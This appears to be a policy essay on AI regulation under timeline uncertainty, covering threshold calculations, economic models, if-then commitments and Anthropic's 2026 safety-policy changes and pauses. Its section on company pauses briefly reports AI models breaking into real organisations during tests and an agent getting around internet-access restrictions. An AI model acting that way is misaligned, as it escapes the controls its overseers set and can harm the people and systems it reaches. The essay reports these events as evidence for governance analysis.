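Suppose the loss would be 20 times the cost of the rule, so C is 1 and L is 20. Then p* is about 17% if the rule prevents 30% of the loss, and 50% if it prevents only 10%. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows the threshold for other values.

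| Loss, as a multiple of the rule's cost | Rule prevents 10% | Rule prevents 30% | Rule prevents 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 33% | 17% |
| 20 | 50% | 17% | 8% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% | 2% |

The values for p come from the earlier comparison of lead times with forecasts. The fast rule also needs time to take effect, so p should exclude cases where the capability arrives before then. The next table uses a six-month order as the fast rule and gives the chance that the capability arrives after the order is in force but before the slower measure is.

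| Slower measure | Near-2027 forecast | Ord's forecast | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year law | 48% | 8% | 28% |
| Seven-year treaty | 77% | 33% | 55% |

At a 17% threshold, the order is worth adopting in every case except the one where the alternative is a two-year law and Toby Ord's forecast is right. At a 50% threshold, it is never worth adopting if a two-year law would otherwise follow, even on the near-2027 forecast. Someone who expects AGI very soon can therefore reasonably oppose a fast rule because it would prevent too little.

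Doubt about effectiveness can matter as much as doubt about dates. Suppose the two-year law is the alternative, p is 28% and e is 30%. The order then has a net benefit of 0.68 times its cost. If the government could find out which forecast was right, it would skip the order under Ord's forecast and adopt it under the near-2027 one, raising the average net benefit to 0.94. If instead p is known to be 28% but e is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, finding out the true value of e would raise the average net benefit to 0.90. A government can also learn about effectiveness sooner than about dates, for example by testing whether inspectors can detect a forbidden training run.

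The two doubts are connected because inspectors will have had less time to prepare if the capability arrives early. So e will probably be low in the futures where the rule is needed most. Some rules could even make e negative. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause could push AI work underground or into less cooperative countries. If the pause exempted national security, AI work could also move into military projects with less openness and democratic oversight.

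A rule can also discourage innovation before it takes effect. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

### When waiting for evidence pays

Governments can also wait for a clearer warning and act then. This avoids the cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, but it works only if the warning comes early enough. If the warning comes at time W, the capability arrives at time T, and the rule has a lead time of ℓ, waiting succeeds only when

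T − W > ℓ

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic could be such a warning. Several forecasts based on the report imply that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive between July and December 2027. If so, a government that started work as soon as the report came out would have time to issue an order that takes six months, but not to pass a law that takes two years.

Let q be the share of early arrivals that give enough notice, and f the chance of a false alarm if the capability does not arrive early. The net benefit of waiting is then

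p·q·(e·L − C) − (1 − p)·f·C

The table uses the same cost, loss and effectiveness as before, with a 10% chance of a false alarm.

| Chance of early arrival (p) | Net benefit of acting now | Waiting is the best choice if enough notice comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | −0.52 | More than 23% of early arrivals |
| 28% | 0.68 | More than 54% |
| 48% | 1.88 | More than about 80% |

In the first row, an immediate rule would do more harm than good, so waiting only has to do better than doing nothing. In the other rows, warnings must be much more reliable, because waiting has to do better than an immediate rule.

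Shorter lead times make waiting more attractive. If warnings are equally likely to come at any point in the 24 months before arrival, an order that takes six months to put in place would be ready in time in 75% of cases, and a law that takes 18 months would be ready in 25%. When p is 28%, waiting is therefore the best choice for a government that has prepared the order in advance, but not for one that would have to pass the law first.

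Ord, writing for Forethought, doubts that clear warnings will come in time. He thinks uncertainty about AI timelines will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude emergency responses will still be possible. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable forecast to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't.

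Ord's argument against waiting for certainty is strong. But a government needs only enough evidence to push p above the threshold before it acts. METR's report made several forecasters change their dates by years, though it did not settle when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

### Rules that are hard to undo

A rule costs less on average if the government can lift it when the danger does not appear. Suppose the rule's cost of 1 is spread evenly over four years, and a review after the first year would end the rule in half of all cases. The average cost then falls to 0.625, and the threshold falls from 17% to about 10%. If the government could not remove the rule and it lasted 12 years, it would cost 3 and the threshold would rise to 50%. Early review reduces the overall cost only if reviewers rarely lift a rule that people still need.

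Bostrom explains how a temporary pause might become permanent without anyone intending it. Each time the end date comes, people may prefer to wait a little longer. The decision may also always fall to people who are neither very old nor very sick, and so have less to lose from another delay. He thinks competition would probably prevent this in most cases, but not if a single body controlled the timing.

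A false start could also turn voters against later rules, even necessary ones. Let k be the average damage to later rules when the capability does not arrive early. The threshold becomes

p* = (C + k) / (e·L + k)

In the running example, a later rule that arrived in time would have a net benefit of 5. If a false start creates a 10% chance that voters will block that rule, k is 0.5 and the threshold rises from 17% to 23%. If the chance is 30%, k is 1.5 and the threshold is 33%.

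An early rule could also help later ones, for instance by training inspectors and making companies keep better records. If this benefit averaged 0.5, k would be −0.5 and the threshold would fall to 9%. An early rule that builds useful, lasting institutions is therefore much easier to justify than one that only stops work.

### What economists' models add

Several economic models examine similar choices in more detail. Their results differ widely, mostly because of one or two assumptions in each.

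#### Slow adoption under uncertain harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back.

People learn about the risk as time passes without a disaster. If the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is μ₀, and a disaster would arrive at an average rate of λ per year, the chance after t quiet years is

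μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

In the paper's example, μ₀ is 20% and λ is 5%, so the chance falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Damage in each sector is one to five times what the sector would produce, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table shows what share of sectors should ideally have switched, calculated from the paper's formula.

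| Years since the start | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years in the slower-growth case and almost 60 in the faster-growth one. A more promising technology should therefore spread more slowly, at least after the first couple of decades. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that this is because a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and because a short delay takes away only a small part of the long-run benefit when growth is fast.

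The result depends on the damage growing with the technology's abilities and being hard to reverse. If the damage in a sector is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however few sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might teach people about misuse or safe use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. If most learning came from use, society would learn little during a long delay.

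Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax can slow adoption, but it cannot change which sectors adopt first, and the most dangerous sectors may also be the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on free adoption by temporarily keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors and leaving the rest alone. However, the model is about adoption, so it is of little use for assessing accidents inside the companies that develop AI.

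#### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Society chooses how long to use it.

The best time to stop is when the value of one more year of life, divided by yearly consumption, equals the ratio of growth to risk, which is 10 here. A year of life in the United States is now worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption, so society should keep going until growth has raised that multiple from six to ten. How long this takes depends on *risk aversion*, which in this model describes how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

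| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, which is below six, so society should not use the AI at all, whichever row of the table applies. The choice between using the AI for 40 years and never using it therefore depends on a difference in risk that no expert could reliably measure.

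The cautious results also disappear if AI saves lives. According to slides by Jones (2025), even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a 25% risk of extinction if AI halved death rates. Extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life keep their value. A person who expects to die of cancer or heart disease may accept a new risk from AI if AI also removes a larger existing risk.

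The basic model assumes that waiting does not make AI safer, so it cannot show when a pause is worthwhile. A separate paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), estimates how much spending on safety is justified. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the risk were spread over two decades, the paper calculates, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending was. In most of its scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if benefits to future generations are ignored.

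For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If spending removed only a tenth of the expected risk, only about a tenth as much would be justified.

#### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it, because everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching increases average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the risk would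 have to be below 33%.

Society can also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk of an immediate launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows the formula's results for several cases.

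| Risk of an immediate launch | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

In Bostrom's models, the best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. He expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. His more detailed models therefore often favour moving quickly until that point, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather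 than a fixed deployment date.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now. On that view, extinction is terrible because it would kill about eight billion people, but the loss of all future generations does not make it worse. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk for later. Someone who cares about future generations could accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk.

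In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the support for faster AI development in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. A critic in the paper's comments argued that its central assumption should not guide society's decisions. The reply was that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries or in future millennia. That describes how governments behave, but it does not show that they are right to ignore future people when the decision could prevent those people from existing.

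The best launch date differs even among people alive today. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Jones similarly finds that people with low consumption would be more willing to gamble. Using a single value for L or C therefore involves an unstated choice about whose losses to count.

### Where effort achieves the most

The model so far covers a government choosing one rule. Governments, charities and researchers also have to divide their staff and money between preparing for early and late arrival. The right split depends on both the probability of each scenario and *leverage*, which is how much a given effort achieves if that scenario occurs. A scenario with a 20% chance deserves as much attention as one with a 60% chance if the same effort achieves three times as much in the less likely one.

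People often assume that their work will matter most if advanced AI arrives soon, because few others will have had time to prepare. It is also easier to plan for AI that resembles today's systems and comes from today's companies. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe overall may still believe that most of the danger comes from it arriving unusually early. People who prepare for an early date can usually switch to slower work if AI doesn't arrive by then, but those who prepare for a late date can't recover the lost time if it arrives early.

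There are also good arguments for focusing on the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive late. Many people who work on AI policy are young and will have more influence in ten years. Some projects, such as building a movement or negotiating certain international agreements, involve many steps that can't all be done at once. A future government may be more willing to regulate. People who think an early arrival would leave very little chance of success may also choose to concentrate on a late one.

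Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) weighs some of these arguments for fully automated AI research arriving by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates two ways to improve the long-term future:

- Reducing the risk of an AI takeover. The benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover.
- Making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The benefit is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

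The multiplication matters because preventing a takeover achieves less if some other disaster then ruins the future. The note gives two people's estimates of how valuable the future would be without a takeover, and both are highest for arrival in 2035. Arrival in 2027 would leave less time to prevent extreme concentrations of power, while arrival in 2045 would make it more likely that China or another authoritarian state was in the lead. To be equally valuable, work to prevent a takeover would have to reduce the risk 29% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one by one estimate, and 54% more by the other.

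Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass that test, and should concentrate on early arrival. Funders should concentrate on arrival closer to 2035, partly because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year on a field with few trained people. Their resources can also grow in the meantime. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, which would multiply its resources by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. For work on improving a future without a takeover, Forethought tentatively favours still later dates, because the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher then.

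These conclusions are about researchers, policy specialists and funders. How much a government can do if dangerous AI capabilities arrive early depends mostly on the powers and staff it already has.

### Hedging against an early date

A government can *hedge* by preparing for several possible arrival dates, with some extra weight on the date when arrival would do the most damage, or it can *bet* on one date and neglect the others. Spending its whole AI budget on emergency powers is a bet on early arrival, and funding only long-term research is a bet on late arrival.

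Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance and effort achieves 1.5 times as much in that case. If each doubling of spending on either scenario adds the same amount of preparation, the best split is proportional to each scenario's probability times the relative effectiveness of effort in it, which is 0.45 for early arrival and 0.70 for late arrival. About 39% of the budget should then go to early arrival, which is more than its 30% probability.

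Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge much more against early arrival. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may have the opposite problem and be close to betting on early arrival. He once thought he had no time to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. When someone's best project would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

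The same reasoning applies to slow public projects. A five-year programme to train inspectors would keep most of its original value on Ord's forecast, but much less on the near-2027 forecast. A government that gives substantial weight to the earlier date should therefore also look for ways to get some inspectors working sooner.

### Are invented numbers worth using?

Nobody knows the true values of p, L, e or C, and critics can fairly say that putting guesses into a formula makes them look like measurements. The people who build these models often agree. Jones calls the yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and wrote that the question of how much to spend on AI safety at first seemed "too open-ended" for standard economics, as DT Next reports. Forethought's note describes several of its inputs as "illegible guesses" and says that estimates made on another day could have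 produced a different best date.

Formal models can also contain ordinary mistakes that are hard to see. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work on growth and extinction to include decisions about pausing. According to a correction published the following year, the code had failed to find the best overall answer, and for some settings the best choice did include a pause.

If L includes human extinction and the loss of every future generation, the threshold falls almost to zero, and the formula seems to justify nearly any rule, including rules that contradict each other. Anyone using it this way therefore has to look for enormous losses from both acting and waiting. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, and that a delay would leave people exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI could reduce.

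A minister who refuses to use numbers still has to make the judgment. Rejecting a fast rule means deciding that p·e·L is smaller than C, even if no one writes it down. Writing down the estimates shows where people disagree. One opponent of the rule may expect the capability to arrive later than its supporters do, while another may accept their date but think the rule would not work. Persuading each of them would take different evidence.

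Ranges also represent the uncertainty better than single values. Let p run from 8% to 48%, e from 10% to 50%, and L from 10 to 100. The average loss that the rule prevents then runs from 0.08 to 24 times the original cost of 1. Because that range extends both below and above 1, the calculation cannot settle whether a rule that costs 1 is worthwhile. It does show that, across these ranges, an equally effective rule would be worthwhile at a cost of 0.05 but not at a cost of 30. With p at 28% and L at 20, a measure that costs 0.05 is worthwhile even if it prevents just 1% of the loss.

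## Rules that tighten when a capability appears

A government that cannot tell whether dangerous capabilities are one year away or twenty can write a strict rule now that takes effect only when AI reaches a stated level of ability. The rule would impose little burden if AI never reached that level, and it would already be written if AI reached it early.

AI policy specialists call such a rule an *if-then commitment*. Holden Karnofsky gave the standard account in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), before he joined Anthropic. A developer or government commits to having certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delaying work on the model if they aren't ready. People who disagree about when the capability will arrive can accept the same commitment, because someone who expects it in 2045 does not expect to need the full protections for many years.

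### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has six parts. Anthropic's early rules on biological weapons show how they fit together:

1. Name the capability. Anthropic chose the ability to help novices make biological weapons.
2. Fix the test. Evaluators examined new models for signs of that ability.
3. Set the trigger, with a margin for error. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.
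4. Name the safeguard. Models past the threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft.
5. Say who decides. Anthropic made the decision itself.
6. Enforce the commitment. Nobody outside the company could do so, because the policy was voluntary.

In May 2025 evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, and Anthropic released it with ASL-3 protections. The trigger worked, but Anthropic did not fully keep a related promise. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 the company promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. By 2025 it had published general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision,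 which Anthropic was able to make because it writes, judges and enforces its own commitments.

The margin in the third step has to cover the time between tests, the time needed for a decision and the time needed to install the safeguard. If these add up to M months, and AI's time horizon doubles every D months, then

trigger = danger level / 2^(M/D)

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, takes one month to decide and needs six months to install the safeguard, so M is 10. If the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours), and D is 4.2 months, the trigger should be no higher than 32 hours. If AI research then speeds up and D halves, a 32-hour trigger would give five months' notice instead of the ten needed, so the trigger would have to fall to about 6 hours.

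A lower trigger gives more notice but also causes more false alarms. The best way to avoid that trade-off is to shorten M by testing more often and preparing safeguards in advance.

### Building capacity before anyone needs it

Winter and Bullock propose that governments do this preparation on a large scale. They call the approach *radical optionality*: governments prepare to regulate without yet imposing heavy rules, so that they can respond well to many possible futures. Their argument has five assumptions:

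- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some governance, because it will have military and other security uses.
- Governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern it well, so those that wait for the uncertainty to resolve may be too late.

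The case for acting now depends most on the last assumption. If a government could create a competent regulator in six months, it could safely wait for better evidence. Europe's late technical standards and the long gap before Illinois begins its audits suggest that creating one takes longer.

Winter and Bullock recommend six kinds of preparation. Companies would report information about their most advanced models, which would also give officials practice handling it securely. Employees could warn the government about dangers without fear of retaliation. Allied governments would share what they know about models. Regulators could update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Governments would build the capacity to test models before release and publish voluntary security standards to help companies protect their models from theft.

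Winter and Bullock expect these measures to have a negligible effect on innovation, with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. That is plausible for whistleblower protection and information sharing, but less certain for testing, because the mandatory tests in their plan could delay a release.

If governments regulate only "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", they leave the hardest decision for later, because people who disagree about the risks will also disagree about when that is clear. An if-then commitment would make part of that decision in advance, but its trigger is of little use without people who can test for it and enforce what follows. Such commitments therefore work well alongside policies that build this capacity in government.

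### Which measures to start first

In 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that the measures he had been recommending would almost certainly be too little if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Those measures, which are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, included outside evaluators, better monitoring of the economy, more chip factories and power stations, and stronger security at AI companies.

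Clark contrasted these "no regret" measures with actions that are worthwhile only if dangerous capabilities arrive soon. For example, a campaigner could dramatise a dangerous misuse of AI to get policymakers' attention. If the danger did not appear, policymakers might ignore the next warning. The demonstration could also give criminals ideas.

The table sorts six measures by lead time and by their value in each case. The lead times are rough estimates based on comparable laws and agencies, and the value ratings are judgments.

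| Measure | Lead time | Value if danger comes within two years | Value if it comes after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger security at AI companies | Months for basic improvements, longer for protection against states | High, because nobody can recall a stolen model | High, if companies keep updating it |
| Incident reporting | About one year | High, because officials hear of accidents sooner | High, because the records show which safeguards fail |
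| Emergency power to stop training | One to two years for a law, then days or weeks to use it | Very high if the law passes in time | Moderate, with a continuing risk of abuse |
| Licensed auditors | About two years | Low, because the first findings may come too late | High |
| Monitoring of computing power | Three years or more | Low, except for simple checks on where chips are | High, because a treaty would depend on it |
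| Sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date | None of their own, since legislators write them into other laws | Low, and harmful if a rule ends too soon | High, because they remove rules that nobody needs |

Security and incident reporting fit Clark's "no regret" description best. Auditors and monitoring of computing power take the longest to put in place, so governments that want them by 2030 need to start soon, even though they would do little good in 2027.

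Emergency powers, more than other policies, rely on dangerous AI arriving soon, but an if-then commitment can make them much less risky if it arrives later. A legislature could pass the power now but allow officials to use it only after AI crosses a stated threshold. It could also add a sunset clause, so that the power lapses after four years unless AI has crossed the threshold or legislators renew it. People who expect dangerous AI in 2045 would then have less reason to fear a permanent power to stop research.

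### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Events in 2026 tested how well such commitments survive competition. Anthropic's original policy listed capability levels and the protections each required to keep risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not provide those protections.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new version contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's safety goals, and regular risk reports with outside review. It no longer includes the promise to pause. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

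Karnofsky (2026) defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical response, he now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

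Critics found this hard to accept from Karnofsky, who had written the 2024 account. One commenter on his post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly presented the policy as an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it. Even if Anthropic had kept the right to revise the policy, people who trusted the company more because of the pledge had relied on something it could withdraw.

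The argument about competitors is a serious objection to one company binding itself, but a much weaker one to a trigger in national law, which would apply to every developer in the country at once. Foreign rivals would still be a problem, but American companies are several months ahead of Chinese ones, which gives them some room to slow down.

### Companies did pause

Anthropic had dropped its pledge, but it and OpenAI both stopped some work later in 2026. The clearest case of a trigger working came on 7 August. Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI had set that level in advance and acted before it was sure the model had reached it.

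Other pauses followed accidents. On 18 August, a month after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three real organisations during tests, announced on 31 August that it had paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped most work on its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later.

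Anthropic slowed down again in the autumn, delaying the main training of its next model from November to at least January and pausing the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay. Staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that even a short pause can produce useful work.

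These pauses show that leading companies can stop valuable work at short notice, even while competing. They are weaker evidence that companies can pause for long, because the companies themselves decided when to stop and restart, and all the pauses that ended did so within weeks.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic kept its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", meaning two years of progress in one. The company and its reviewers took several positions on this threshold within four months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces most of those positions, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports on the filing of 2 November.

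| Date in 2026 | Source of the judgment | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Anthropic's stock-market filing | "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97; the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
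| Early November | Ajeya Cotra of METR, speaking for herself | Anthropic appeared to have crossed it |
| 9 November | Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's next filing | The company had met it |

Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. The statements of 9 and 10 November are also compatible, because the first was about one model and the second was about Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

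Even with a numerical threshold, Anthropic had to choose a baseline, estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI, and decide whether expected progress counted. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that progress on the public test scores was only about 1.4 times as fast, because Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run and such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had not relied mainly on those scores, which were the only part of its analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk, reports both arguments.

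Better measurement would help, but a trigger also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. METR's best estimate from Anthropic's capabilities index (1.9) would not trigger a threshold of 2, but the upper end of METR's interval (2.8) would. A government that considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm should use the upper end or set a lower threshold.

The burden of proof matters for the same reason. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but judged the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, which would have been too late under a rule requiring the developer to prove safety in advance.

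### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages on the speed-up at Anthropic, and Anthropic could redact anything in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains that METR could then only tell readers that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions for Anthropic, is the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV, so he has a senior role in both applying the policy and explaining it publicly.

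His concern about giving other developers a roadmap is a good reason not to publish everything, but a company can show a regulator a training method that it keeps from competitors. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. If a regulator with its own technical staff decided whether the trigger had been met, the public would have to trust the regulator's judgment instead of that of the company with the most to lose.

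### When money and speed work against the trigger

Competition can weaken a commitment long before a company breaks it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that Anthropic told investors its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. Rijo puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Much of that money is due whether or not Anthropic is training new models, so a long pause would be very expensive.

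The response to the threshold was correspondingly limited. Anthropic had planned to record all critical AI development, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, do more security research, and check its models' behaviour more thoroughly. None of these plans required it to stop training. Its policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but according to Zinner, Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

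In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (October 2026), Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone. A month later the company went slightly further. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that a runaway loop would take six more generations of Claude to reach extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for a law would add about 12 to 18 months. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that Anthropic may extend, and argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

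The people watching for a fast loop could also notice it late. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. If it did cross its threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to announce this, long enough for AI's time horizon to double.

Defenders of triggers can answer that Anthropic's threshold allows for this problem, because progress the company expects can count toward meeting it. Benchmark scores describe research that has already happened, so a company that waits for them will always be late. Forecasts give more notice but are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

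A legislature could deal with part of the delay by having a waiting period begin automatically once a developer's own estimate came close to the threshold. The wait would last until an outside evaluator agreed that the safeguards were ready. The developer would then have a strong reason to share its evidence quickly, since a dispute over whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2 would prolong the wait.
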